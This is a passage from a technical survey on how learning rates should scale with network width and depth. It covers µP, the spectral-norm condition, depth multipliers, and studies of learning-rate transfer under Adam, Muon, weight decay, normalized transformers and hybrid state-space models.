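Chen and colleagues studied Muon without momentum in language models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. The learning rate η fixes the size of a Muon step, so noise can't lengthen the step, but it can turn it away from the true gradient. If ρ is the share of the full-batch descent that an average minibatch update achieves, the expected loss stops falling when the curvature along the update reaches 2ρ/η. With η = 0.02, this threshold is 100 for a full batch (ρ = 1) and 25 for a minibatch with ρ = 0.25.

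For gradient descent on a parabola, the loss stops falling at the same point where each step exactly reverses the last. With Muon, the two don't coincide. In the language-model runs, the loss was near the point where it stops falling, but successive updates were far from reversing each other. Larger batches brought them closer to reversal. A stability limit measured with AdamW or SGD therefore can't be assumed to hold for Muon, even at the same batch size.

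## Choosing learning rates that hold as networks grow wider and deeper

The best learning rate for one network can be far too high for a wider one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, at widths from 256 to 8,192. With the usual settings, the best learning rate for SGD shifted by about a factor of ten over this range. The widest network trained very badly or diverged at the rate that suited the narrowest one.

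The remedy is to rescale the learning rate as in the first section, η = η₀ × width^c, with an exponent c that keeps training stable and nontrivial. Training is stable if the signals inside the network don't grow without limit as the width increases, and nontrivial if it still changes what a very wide network computes. A parametrization is a set of such exponents for the initial weights, multipliers and learning rates of every layer. It specifies how these settings change with width, but not their starting values.

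### A hidden layer under Adam

A neuron in a hidden layer with n inputs x₁, …, x_n, each of size about 1, computes the sum z = w₁x₁ + … + w_n·x_n before applying its threshold. The initial weights are random, so the terms have random signs and mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as √n. Initial weights of size 1/√n, the standard choice, therefore keep z at about 1 for any width.

In a training step, the terms don't cancel. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to z, the gradient for weight w_j is g·x_j. Adam moves each weight by about η against its gradient. When the network sees the same input again, the change in weight j has changed the sum by

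Δw_j · x_j ≈ −η · sign(g·x_j) · x_j = −η · sign(g) · |x_j|

Every term has the same sign, so z changes by about ηn. For an input that only partly resembles the first one, z changes by a fraction of ηn. The change stays the same at every width only if η is proportional to 1/n, so c = −1.

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.001. One step then changes z by about 0.26. The next table shows what happens at width 4,096 with different exponents.

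| Exponent c | Learning rate at width 4,096 | Change in z per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| −1/2 | 0.00025 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 0.0000625 | 0.26 |
| −3/2 | 0.0000156 | 0.064 |

With a constant learning rate, one step changes z by four times its initial size. With c = −3/2, the change shrinks toward zero as the network widens. An exponent of −1/2 would be right if the terms of the update had random signs, as the initial terms do.

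With c = −1, each weight at width 4,096 starts at about 0.016 and moves by 0.4 per cent of its starting value in one step. At width 256, each weight moves by 1.6 per cent of its starting value. The wider network's weights move relatively less, but there are more of them and their combined effect is the same.

### Why layers need different rules

The other layers need different exponents. *Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with a small linear network, f(x) = (V·U)x, where x is a single number, U holds the n input weights and V the n output weights. Under the standard parametrization, the entries of U have size 1 and those of V have size 1/√n. One step of SGD with a learning rate of 1 replaces V by V + θU and U by U + θV, where θ is a number of order 1 that depends on the error. The output becomes

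(V·U + θ|U|² + θ|V|² + θ²·U·V) x

The term θ|U|² comes from training the output weights, and θ|V|² comes from training the input weights. Since |U|² is about n and |V|² is about 1, the output explodes as the width n grows. Lowering the learning rate to 1/n prevents this, because the two terms become about θ and θ/n. But at width 4,096, the input weights contribute only about 1/4,096 as much as the output weights.

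The same imbalance appeared in transformers. Under the standard parametrization, the scores for the next token changed too much in wide models, while the word embeddings changed by an amount that didn't depend on width. A learning rate low enough to keep the scores from changing too much therefore leaves the embeddings almost untrained. This explains why a transformer of width 8,192 did worse under the standard parametrization than under µP, even with a tuned learning rate.

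For the linear network, µP starts each entry of V at size 1/n and uses a learning rate of 1/n for V and n for U. The two terms become θ|U|²/n and θn|V|², which are both about θ at any width.

The table gives the rules for general networks. In it, n is the width, and "constant" means the same at every width. The multiplier is a fixed number that scales the layer's weights whenever the network uses them.

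| Layer | Parametrization | Initial variance | Multiplier | Adam learning rate | SGD learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights and biases | Standard | constant | 1 | constant | constant |
| Input weights and biases | µP | constant | 1 | constant | n |
| Hidden weights | Standard | 1/n | 1 | constant | constant |
| Hidden weights | µP | 1/n | 1 | 1/n | constant |
| Output weights | Standard | 1/n | 1 | constant | constant |
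| Output weights | µP | constant | 1/n | constant | n |

Under SGD, the learning rate for the hidden layers needs no correction because their gradients pass backward through the output multiplier and already shrink as 1/n. Adam removes the scale of the gradient, so the learning rate for these layers must shrink as 1/n instead.

The output row describes the same training as the linear example, although its entries differ. If one multiplies a layer's multiplier by a factor q and divides its initial weights by q, the initial network is unchanged. Training is also unchanged if one divides Adam's learning rate by q, or SGD's by q². SGD needs the extra factor of q because its updates scale with the gradient, which contains the multiplier. With q = n, the multiplier becomes 1, the initial weights have size 1/n, and both learning rates fall as 1/n.

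For transformers, µP also changes the scaling of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. Attention takes the dot product of two vectors of length d, a query and a key. The usual formula divides this product by √d, because the dot product of unrelated vectors typically grows as √d. During training, queries and keys become correlated and the product grows as d, so µP divides by d. The difference matters only if a wider model uses longer vectors. If it instead has more attention heads of the same size, d stays constant.

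In practice, developers choose a base width and replace n in the table with the ratio of the actual width to the base width. The parametrization then differs from the standard one only at widths other than the base width.

### Frozen features and changing features

µP is one choice among infinitely many sets of exponents. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified all of them by what happens as the width goes to infinity. Every stable and nontrivial parametrization leads to one of two kinds of limit. Either the features, meaning the outputs of the hidden neurons, stay frozen at their initial values, or they keep changing during training.

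It may seem odd that a network could learn with frozen features. Suppose that the output adds up n features, each multiplied by a weight of size 1/√n. If training shifts every feature by 1/√n in the helpful direction, the output changes by

n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1

At width 4,096, shifting each feature by 1.6 per cent is enough to change the output completely. As the width grows, the shift in each feature goes to zero, but the network can still fit the data.

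In this limit, the network behaves like the linear model that Meterez and colleagues built around a checkpoint, except that the starting point is the random initialization. Its training depends on the weights only through the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel describes how a training step on example x′ changes the output for example x. It stays constant during training, which makes this limit easy to analyse.

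If the output weights have size 1/n instead, a shift of 1/√n in every feature changes the output by only 1/√n. For the output to change by order 1, the features must also change by order 1, as they do under µP. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) trained plain multilayer networks of various widths under µP and under the neural tangent parametrization, which leads to the frozen limit. The relative change in the features was about the same at every width under µP, but shrank as width grew under the neural tangent parametrization.

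The contrast also appears in networks of finite width. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) in which a 200-neuron network learns to imitate a three-neuron network. When the output multiplier was small, the neurons' weights grew and turned toward the three directions used by the target network. When the multiplier was 300 times as large, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

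Researchers usually want the limit in which features change, because a network with frozen features can't adapt them to the data and often needs many more examples. For Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word, the limit with frozen features performs no better than a trivial model. The learning rate makes no difference in that limit, although it matters at finite width.

*Tensor Programs V* argues that only µP can make the best settings carry over between widths. Yang and Hu proved that µP is the only stable parametrization in which every layer receives the largest update that doesn't make training blow up. Under any other rule that learns features, at least one layer stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, so its learning rate has no effect there and no value is best. That layer's best learning rate in a finite network therefore has no optimum to approach as the network widens.

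The argument is a heuristic about infinite networks, although Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, has since proved that learning rates transfer in networks without nonlinearities. Applying the argument to real networks assumes that they approximate infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this assumption the Discretization Hypothesis, by analogy with solving a differential equation on a grid, where a finer grid gives a smaller error. On this view, making a network finite saves computation but generally makes the network worse. The hypothesis has no precise statement or proof yet. It would be false if finite networks had some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

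### The same rule in terms of stretching

The table needs separate rows for input, hidden and output weights, but one condition covers them all. Yang, Simon and Bernstein state it in terms of the spectral norm of a matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If a layer has n_in inputs and n_out outputs, both its weight matrix W and each update ΔW should satisfy

spectral norm ∝ √(n_out / n_in)

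A vector of n features of size about 1 has length about √n. To turn a vector of length √n_in into one of length √n_out, a matrix has to stretch it by √(n_out/n_in). The condition on W keeps the features at size about 1, and the condition on ΔW makes them change by a similar amount.

For a hidden layer of width 4,096, the condition gives the following.

| Matrix | Typical entry | Root of the sum of squared entries | Spectral norm |
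|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 1/64 | 64 | 2 |
| Update from one example | 1/4,096 | 1 | 1 |

The update's entries are only 1/64 the size of the weights, but the update can stretch a vector half as much as the weights can. An update from one example acts only along the direction of the features that produced it, while a random matrix spreads its effect over thousands of directions. The layer receives those same features when it next sees the example.

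This shows an error in some earlier work on optimizers, including Bernstein's own. The methods in that work kept the sum of squared entries of the update in a fixed proportion to that of the weights, as if both matrices had the same structure. With these methods, widening a network from 256 to 4,096 would make the updates four times too large.

Real updates average over many examples, so they act in more than one direction. The derivation assumes that the batch size doesn't grow with the width and that the examples' contributions don't cancel. In classifiers of width 300 trained on CIFAR-10, even updates from large batches had an effective number of directions below 10, out of a possible 300. This supports the assumption, but the networks were small and the task had only ten classes. Compute-optimal language models are trained on more data as they grow, and their critical batch size rises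 with the data.

To recover µP for SGD, one sets the typical size of the initial weights to

(1/√n_in) × min(1, √(n_out/n_in))

and makes the learning rate proportional to n_out/n_in. For hidden layers of equal width, this gives weights of size 1/√n and a constant learning rate. For an output layer with a fixed number of outputs, both the weights and the learning rate fall as 1/n. The same formula also covers layers whose widths differ, which the earlier tables didn't treat in a uniform way.

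The condition also suggests how to scale Muon, whose updates are about equally large in every direction. A square matrix that keeps the length of every vector unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 at any width, so a hidden layer's learning rate under Muon should not need to change with width. A layer that expands 4,096 inputs to 16,384 outputs needs its learning rate multiplied by 2, and a layer with the reverse shape needs it multiplied by ½.

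These factors depend on how the developer normalizes the update. If the developer rescales Muon's updates so that their entries have the same typical size at every width, as Adam's do, the spectral norm grows as √n and the learning rate has to fall as 1/√n. Adam's learning rate has to fall as 1/n, because its updates concentrate on a few directions. Developers therefore can't reuse an exponent derived for one optimizer with another without checking the spectral norm of the second optimizer's updates.

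### Tuning a small model to train a large one

µP became popular because it promised to make tuning cheap. *Tensor Programs V* uses the name µTransfer for copying settings from a small proxy model to a large target. It applies to the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, the scale of the initial weights and the multipliers. It doesn't apply to settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, because their best values also depend on the amount of data.

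One test of µP used a translation model with 40 million parameters as the target and a proxy a quarter as wide. The same total computation was enough to try 64 combinations of settings on the proxy but only 5 on the target. Across 25 repeats of each search, the median score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.33 with transferred settings and 35.00 with direct tuning. Training diverged when settings were copied from the proxy without µP.

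The larger tests used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, and a version of GPT-3.

| Target | Parameters | Proxy's parameters | Loss with baseline settings | Loss with transferred settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 13 million | 1.995 | 1.970 |
| BERT-large | 350 million | 13 million | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 40 million | 2.03 | 1.98 |

The settings for both BERT models came from one search on the 13-million-parameter proxy. The search covered 256 combinations, each trained for 100,000 steps, and used about as much computation as training BERT-large once. For GPT-3, the team reduced the width from 4,096 to 256, and the search used 7 per cent of the computation needed to train the full-width model.

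The two models in the GPT-3 comparison differed in more than their hyperparameters. The team retrained the baseline to rule out differences in code, but mistakenly gave it a different position encoding. They also trained the transferred model in 32-bit arithmetic after it had often diverged, whereas the baseline used 16-bit. Either difference could account for some of the 0.05-nat gain. The published settings may also have been poorly tuned, like the AdamW recipe that Wen and colleagues tested. The result is stronger evidence that settings from a model 168 times smaller can train a large one well than of how much µP improves the loss.

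The team also tested whether extra width helps when the settings stay fixed, by training four-layer transformers of widths from 256 to 32,768 on GPT-3's data under µP. At nearly every point in training, the wider models had a loss no higher than that of the narrower ones. The exception was a short period around 100 million tokens, which may have been noise because the team trained each model only once. Under the standard parametrization with a high learning rate, wider models could do worse. Comparing two widths early in training can therefore reveal mistakes in an implementation of µP, and it takes little compute.

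### Adding layers

Depth is harder to handle than width because the layers act one after another. In plain networks, the behaviour depends on the ratio of depth to width, as Roberts and Yaida showed, so making both infinite gives different results depending on how fast each grows. Most modern networks avoid this with residual connections, in which each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream:

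h(next) = h + s·F(h)

F is the layer's own computation, called the residual branch, and s is a multiplier. According to Simon and colleagues, taking the width and depth limits in either order gives the same result if the parametrization is sensible.

Choosing s involves the same two kinds of sum as width does. If each of L layers has a branch with an output of size 1, random contributions add up to √L and aligned ones to L. For 64 layers, this gives the following totals.

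| Multiplier s | Total of random contributions | Total of aligned contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 |
| 1/√64 = 1/8 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/64 | 0.125 | 1 |

With s = 1/√L, the branches are random at initialization and together add an amount of order 1 to the stream. As L grows, the stream behaves as if it followed a stochastic differential equation, with each layer giving it a small random push. With s = 1/L, the random pushes average out, and the stream changes smoothly from layer to layer, as in an ordinary differential equation.

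The two choices of s also affect how much each branch can learn. Training tends to align the changes in different layers, so if every branch changes by an amount δ, the stream changes by about L·s·δ. Keeping the stream's change at 1 requires δ = 1/√L when s = 1/√L, and δ = 1 when s = 1/L. In a 64-layer network, each branch can therefore change by about an eighth of its size when s = 1/√L and by its full size when s = 1/L.

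Whether this matters depends on what is inside the branch. If a branch has one weight matrix, its output is proportional to that matrix, and many small changes add up to a large one without loss. If it has two matrices in a row, as the feedforward part of a transformer does, its output also contains a term that multiplies the two changes together. These terms total L·s·δ², which falls as 1/√L under the first rule but stays at 1 under the second. So with s = 1/√L, each branch of a very deep transformer comes close to the frozen regime, though the network as a whole still learns.

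This is the main argument for s = 1/L, which Dey and colleagues (2025) used in CompleteP, a parametrization for transformers. Simon and colleagues cite that work as evidence that transformers in the two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions. The argument for s = 1/√L is that it preserves the random differences between layers, which nearly vanish from the stream at initialization when s = 1/L.

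### A power of −3/2

A third rule changes the learning rate according to the number of layers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derive

η ∝ L^(−3/2)

for convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. Jelassi and colleagues (2023) had found the same exponent for plain multilayer networks. The name "multi-path" refers to the parallel routes that a signal can take through a network with residual connections.

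Wu and colleagues calculate how much the first step of SGD changes the sum z in each neuron. They square this change, average it over all layers and require the average to equal 1. To first order, the average is proportional to η²L³, so η must scale as L^(−3/2). This requirement is looser than µP's because it lets some layers change much more than others.

L is an effective depth that counts the updates a signal passes through. A residual block counts as one update, and a transformer block counts as two because it has an attention and a feedforward branch. Going from 12 to 48 transformer blocks roughly quadruples L, so the learning rate should fall by a factor of 8.

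To test the rule, they trained image classifiers of different depths for one epoch (one pass over the data) and picked the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss. They used SGD without momentum and repeated every experiment with three random seeds. The table gives the fitted exponents.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | −1.34 | −1.39 | −1.33 |
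| Residual | −1.44 | −1.36 | −1.57 |
| Vision transformer | −1.44 | −1.37 | −1.18 |

Eight of the nine exponents are closer to zero than −1.5, so the rule usually lowers the learning rate too much. When depth increases fourfold, an exponent of −1.18 means dividing the learning rate by about 5, whereas the rule divides it by 8. Wu and colleagues attribute the differences to finite depth, since the number of input and output layers stays the same as the network gets deeper. The exponent also depends on the optimizer. With Adam, it was −1.21 for convolutional networks and −1.27 for residual ones. Batch normalization, which rescales a layer's signals using statistics of the minibatch, changed the residual network's exponent from −1.44 to −1.70. That is further from −1.5, although the paper describes it as a move toward that value.

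Even so, the rule was useful for choosing a learning rate. Wu and colleagues tuned a vision transformer at one depth, then compared two ways of predicting the best rate at other depths. Copying the tuned rate unchanged was off by a median factor of about 2.1, compared with 1.14 for the rule. After three epochs, the rule gave a lower loss than copying at six of seven depths.

### Which depth rule to use

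The exponent of −3/2 appears to contradict earlier results. Bordelon and colleagues (2023) combined µP with s = 1/√L and found that the same learning rate worked across depths in residual networks and vision transformers. Wu and colleagues also use a factor of 1/√L in their residual networks, yet their learning rate falls steeply with depth.

Much of the conflict arises because Bordelon and colleagues multiply the branch by the factor, while Wu and colleagues build it into the initial weights. By the equivalence for SGD given earlier, moving a factor of 1/√L from the weights to the multiplier increases the learning rate of those weights by a factor of L. For a branch with one weight matrix, Wu and colleagues' L^(−3/2) therefore becomes L^(−1/2). The two results still differ by a factor of √L, so the placement of the factor explains only two thirds of the difference in exponent. The rest could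 arise because Wu and colleagues fix the size of the first update, while Bordelon and colleagues analyse a limit of the whole training process.

The choice between 1/L and 1/√L changes the trained network. Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule with 1/√L, called Depth-µP, but noted that analyses of infinite depth run into difficulties when a branch contains several layers. Transformers have such branches, which favours 1/L for language models. Simon and colleagues nevertheless consider it unclear which limit is more important to study.

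The −3/2 rule only adjusts the learning rate and doesn't determine which kind of limit a network should approach. The experiments behind it used image classifiers and mostly short runs with SGD. Language models train for much longer with AdamW, and even on images, the exponent was weaker with Adam. The rule is a reasonable starting point for a learning-rate search on a deeper language model, but the evidence is too limited to justify skipping the search.

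## Why learning-rate transfer works at finite width, and where it fails

The theory behind µP takes the width to infinity while the number of training steps and the dataset stay fixed. In practice, wider language models are trained on more data. At a constant depth, a model sixteen times as wide has about 256 times as many parameters, so at 20 tokens per parameter and a constant batch size it also takes about 256 times as many steps. The number of steps soon far exceeds the width, and the infinite-width limit is no longer guaranteed to apply.

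Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, point out a second difficulty. Wider networks keep reaching lower losses, so the loss must still be some way from its infinite-width value, but the best learning rate has already stopped changing with width. Whatever determines the best learning rate must therefore converge at a smaller width than the loss does.

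### How fast the best rate has to settle

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, turn this into a precise condition. Suppose that the lowest loss at width n is above its infinite-width limit by an amount proportional to n^(−α), and that the best learning rate differs from its own limit by an amount proportional to n^(−β). Near the minimum, the loss is roughly quadratic in the learning rate. Using the narrow network's best rate on a very wide one therefore costs an amount proportional to n^(−2β). Transfer is fast if this cost shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires

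β > α/2

With α = 0.5, making the small network 16 times as wide divides the loss gap by 4. It also divides the extra loss from transferring the learning rate by 4 if β = 0.25, or by 16 if β = 0.5.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that the same condition determines whether transfer takes less compute than a grid search on the final model. The saving depends on how many hyperparameters one tunes. With α = β = 0.5, multiplying the compute budget by 1,000 shrinks the loss gap by a factor of 5.6 with transfer, whether one tunes one hyperparameter or four. With direct tuning, the factor is 4.6 for one hyperparameter and 3.2 for four.

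µP does not guarantee that β exceeds α/2. In one of their examples, a two-layer network learned whether a point in 64 dimensions lies inside or outside a sphere. The best learning rate under µP kept creeping upward with width, and the fitted β was about α/2, so transfer had no advantage over direct tuning. Such a task needs a very large number of neurons, which may be why narrow networks say little about wide ones. In another example, the best rate shifted abruptly at width 8,192. By contrast, for regression on fixed random features, they could prove that transfer is fast. The setting there was the strength of a penalty on large coefficients, and its best value approached the limit at least as fast as the loss did.

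### A proof for linear networks

The clearest theoretical result so far covers networks without nonlinearities. Hayou considers

f(x) = V·W_L ⋯ W₁·W₀·x

with full-batch gradient descent on squared error. Only the L middle matrices learn, while W₀ and V keep their random starting values. After any number of steps, the output is a polynomial in the learning rate η, with coefficients that depend on the initial weights. The question is what happens to those coefficients as the width n grows.

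After one training step, the network's output is a polynomial in the learning rate η. The terms in η² and higher powers come from several layers changing together. As the width n grows, the coefficient of η² shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2), that of η³ at least as fast as n^(−1), and so on. In the limit of infinite width, only the linear term in η remains, so the loss is a parabola in η. For a single training example whose input features have an average square of 1, the output starts near zero and each of the L trained layers moves it by ηy toward the target y, so it reaches the target when η = 1/L. At finite width, the best learning rate differs from 1/L by at most order n^(−1/2).

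The standard parametrization starts the output weights √n times larger. These weights multiply the first step's change in the output twice, once in the gradient and once when the network computes its new output, so the output moves about n times as far. The best learning rate therefore falls toward zero as the width grows, roughly as 1/n in Hayou's experiments.

From the second step on, higher powers of η no longer vanish. Hayou still proves that all the coefficients converge to fixed values and that the best rate converges to a positive constant, provided the limiting loss has a single minimum. But the proof gives no speed of convergence after the first step, so it can't show that β exceeds α/2 over a whole run. It also holds the number of steps fixed as the width goes to infinity. Experiments with nonlinear networks and Adam also showed transfer, but they ran for at most 100 steps on small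 artificial datasets.

### Quantities that settle early

Noci and colleagues found that the sharpness becomes independent of width at smaller widths than the loss does. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 under µP and multiplied the Hessian by the factor that µP implies for the learning rate. The sharpness then followed nearly the same curve at every width, rising to about 2/η and staying there. The losses at different widths drifted apart as training went on, and so did the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel. The distance between these eigenvalues and those of a very wide network grew roughly as the square of the training time.

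Under the neural tangent parametrization, the sharpness rose less in wider networks, and the best learning rate moved with width. This agrees with the theory, because sharpness can hardly rise if the features don't change. A two-layer linear network shows why µP behaves differently. Three aggregate quantities fully describe its training, and under µP the equations for them don't contain the width. Width matters only through their random initial values, which deviate from the infinite-width limit by about 1/√n at width n.

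The matching sharpness curves are weaker evidence than they look, because self-stabilization holds the sharpness near 2/η in any network that reaches the edge of stability. Networks trained at the same η would therefore reach the same sharpness even if their best learning rates differed. The depth experiments are more informative. With one layer per residual branch and a multiplier of 1/√L, the sharpness curves coincided across depths while staying below 2/η, and the learning rate transferred. With two layers per branch, the curves separated and the learning rate did not transfer, which fits the argument for 1/L in the previous section. Late in training with cross-entropy, the sharpness began to fall at a time that depended on the width, and the best learning rate shifted slightly.

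Ghosh and colleagues propose a more direct explanation, in which a few directions in each weight matrix determine the best rate. To test it, they averaged recent weights to remove the oscillations, so that the change in loss at each step was close to the dot product of the gradient and the update. For a weight matrix with gradient G and update ΔW, this dot product is the sum of the eigenvalues of

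½(GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG)

Adding up only the k largest eigenvalues in magnitude gives the part of the loss change that comes from the k most important directions.

They applied this to four-layer Llama-style transformers trained on Wikipedia text with Adam and µP. The top 60 directions in each matrix produced most of the decrease in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. The other directions accounted for most of the benefit of extra width, but their contribution changed little with the learning rate near its best value. The learning rate tuned at width 128 was therefore nearly optimal for networks up to 16 times as wide, even though the loss gap shrank only as n^(−0.52).

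With Muon, the decrease in loss was spread over more directions, and the best learning rate shifted more with width. The best rate from width 128 was clearly a poor choice for the widest models. This contrast supports the explanation, but only qualitatively. When Ghosh and colleagues compared learning rates, they also chose k with a procedure that looks for a width-independent top part and a flat remainder, which makes both easier to find.

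### Three measures and the embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, ask what µP adds in practice. A stable optimum isn't enough to answer this, since anyone who has fitted a trend to the best learning rates can redefine the rate to make it look constant. They describe the loss at width n and learning rate η by

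L = L∞ + A·n^(−α) + ½C·n^γ·(ν − ν∞ − B·n^(−β))², where ν = log₂ η

The first two terms give the best loss at each width, and the last gives the cost of missing the best rate. They derive three measures from the fit. The prediction error ℰ is the mean squared difference between the formula and the measured losses. The robustness exponent is

κ = α − 2β + γ

and it describes how the cost of transfer changes relative to the remaining loss gap. A negative κ means that the cost shrinks faster. If γ = 0, this is the condition β > α/2 again. The third measure is how far a parametrization's predicted loss at infinite width lies above that of the best one tested, because a method could transfer perfectly and still train badly.

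The experiments used GPT-style transformers of widths 128 to 2,048, trained on educational web pages with AdamW for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each. µP had a prediction error of 0.0034 and κ = −2.64. The standard parametrization also had a strongly negative κ, and its loss at infinite width was only slightly worse. But its prediction error was about three times as large, because training was often unstable near the best learning rate.

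Their standard parametrization already used a learning rate proportional to 1/n in every layer, so it differed from µP in only four ways. They tested all 16 combinations of these differences.

| Setting | Standard | µP | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | 1/n | constant | Accounts for nearly all of µP's advantage |
| Divisor of attention scores | √d | d | Large positive κ when changed alone in either parametrization |
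| Learning rate of layer normalization | 1/n | constant | Raising it made standard training less stable; lowering it hardly affected µP |
| Initial variance of output weights | 1/n | 1/n² | Little effect, except some instability at small widths |

The standard parametrization with a constant embedding learning rate matched µP on all three measures, while µP with one scaled as 1/n, where n is the width, became unstable. The embedding layer looks up one vector per token rather than summing n terms as a hidden neuron does, so a larger width doesn't amplify its updates. A uniform 1/n rule therefore needlessly cuts the embedding learning rate sixteenfold between widths 128 and 2,048.

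Slowing the embedding layer's learning partway through a µP run left a final loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2, with larger gaps for earlier changes. Speeding it up early in a standard run removed the instabilities. Kalra and Barkeshli had expected a slow layer to delay learning, but they have no full explanation for why it destabilizes training.

The experiment shows why µP beats a uniform 1/n rule, but not why the hidden layers need 1/n. The attention result is also hard to interpret as a rule about width, because the attention vectors had length d = 64 throughout, so replacing √d by d divided the scores by an extra factor of 8 at every width. Each configuration was run with only one random seed. When the best learning rate hardly moves, the exact value of κ means little, because almost any large β fits, and Kalra and Barkeshli capped it at 2.

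### Alignment or weight decay

The 1/n rule for hidden layers assumes that all the terms in an update's effect have the same sign. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, measured this alignment between updates and signals in real networks and found that it was partial and changed a great deal during training. If the effect of an update grows as n^p, with p between ½ and 1, the learning rate should fall as n^(−p), so the 1/n rule reduces it more than necessary as width grows.

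Everett and colleagues derived separate learning-rate exponents for each layer under different alignment assumptions. Kalra and Barkeshli cite this work as showing that learning rates still transfer without full alignment. At least for networks of practical width, this is evidence against the heuristic from *Tensor Programs V* that only µP lets the best settings transfer.

Another explanation is that weight decay is mainly responsible for learning-rate transfer after the early part of training. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice* (2025), Kosson, Welborn and colleagues compare two forms of weight decay. AdamW's usual decay is proportional to ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so when µP lowers η in a wider network, it also weakens the decay. Independent weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction λ at each step, whatever the learning rate. In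 Llama models trained on 20 billion tokens with µP, the learning rate transferred well only with independent decay. It transferred poorly with the usual form in longer runs, and transfer without decay was between the two.

A rough calculation shows how the form of decay could matter so much. Suppose that Adam changes a weight by about η at each step, with random signs. Each step adds η² to the weight's average square, and decay removes a fraction 2ηλ of that square. The two balance when the average square is η/(2λ), so the size of an update relative to the weight is

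η / √(η/(2λ)) = √(2ηλ)

At width 256, a learning rate of η = 0.001 and a weight decay of λ = 0.1 give relative updates of 1.4 per cent. At width 4,096, µP divides η by 16. The relative updates then fall to 0.35 per cent with the usual form of decay, but stay at 1.4 per cent with independent decay, which keeps the product ηλ the same. Once the weights reach this balance, independent decay therefore cancels the reduction in relative updates that µP makes at the start. That would help transfer if full alignment holds only early in training.

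Kalra and Barkeshli's results only partly fit this account. They kept ηλ constant across widths, as independent decay does, and varied its strength. Moderate decay made the losses more predictable, but the most stable parametrizations transferred well without decay, and decay was not enough to make the least stable ones transfer well. In runs with 20 tokens per parameter, stronger decay moved κ from negative values toward zero, so transfer became less robust.

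An experiment to separate these explanations would have to vary the embedding rate, the hidden-layer exponent and the form of weight decay together, and retune the overall learning rate at every width. The runs would have to last several times 1/(ηλ) steps, roughly the time weight decay needs to take full effect. If weight decay is the main cause, the learning rate should transfer in short runs with any form of decay, but in long runs only with the independent form. If the embedding rate is the main cause, correcting it should be enough for transfer in long runs too, even without weight decay. If alignment is the main cause, the hidden-layer exponent that transfers best should vary with the alignment measured in the same runs. More than one explanation could be true, since transfer can fail separately in the embedding and the hidden layers.

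### Normalized transformers

The normalized transformer, or nGPT, needs neither weight decay nor warmup. It rescales its weight vectors to length 1 at every training step and also rescales the signals between layers to length 1. Some of its settings already depend on model size, but Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) found in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* that its best learning rate still changed with width and training length.

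They measured partial alignment in these networks, as Everett and colleagues had in ordinary ones, and derived a hidden-layer learning rate proportional to n^(−3/4). Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096 therefore divides the rate by 8, rather than by 16 as in µP. Their version, νGPT, also scales the embedding learning rate as n^(−1/2), because each entry of a vector of length 1 is typically about 1/√n in size. Each residual block's contribution scales as 1/depth, and the overall learning rate scales as the number of steps to the power −1/3.

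In 12-layer models trained for 80,000 steps on about 21 billion tokens, νGPT had almost exactly the same best learning rate across widths, and its loss was no worse than a well-tuned nGPT's. The learning rate also transferred somewhat better across width with νGPT than with a version of µP adapted to the same architecture.

The learning rate transferred in a long run without weight decay, so decay isn't always necessary for transfer. But normalization also fixes the size of the weights, so this result doesn't rule out the broader idea that transfer depends on controlling the relative size of updates. In νGPT, the relative size of updates falls as n^(−1/4). This exponent is halfway between the −1/2 that µP gives at the start of training and the zero that independent decay gives later.

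### Transformer–state-space hybrids

A state-space model keeps a running state of limited size as it reads a sequence, instead of comparing tokens with one another. Several recent language models combine transformer layers with state-space layers, often of a type called Mamba. Some of Mamba's operations violate the conditions of the theory behind µP, and Chennuru Vankadara and colleagues (2024) derived special rules for them.

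Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, compared these special rules with plain µP. They trained seven architectures, six of them with state-space layers, at widths 256, 512 and 1,024. With plain µP and AdamW, the best learning rate was the same at every width for all seven. With the special rules, it changed with width in all six that had state-space layers, and under the standard parametrization it changed in all seven.

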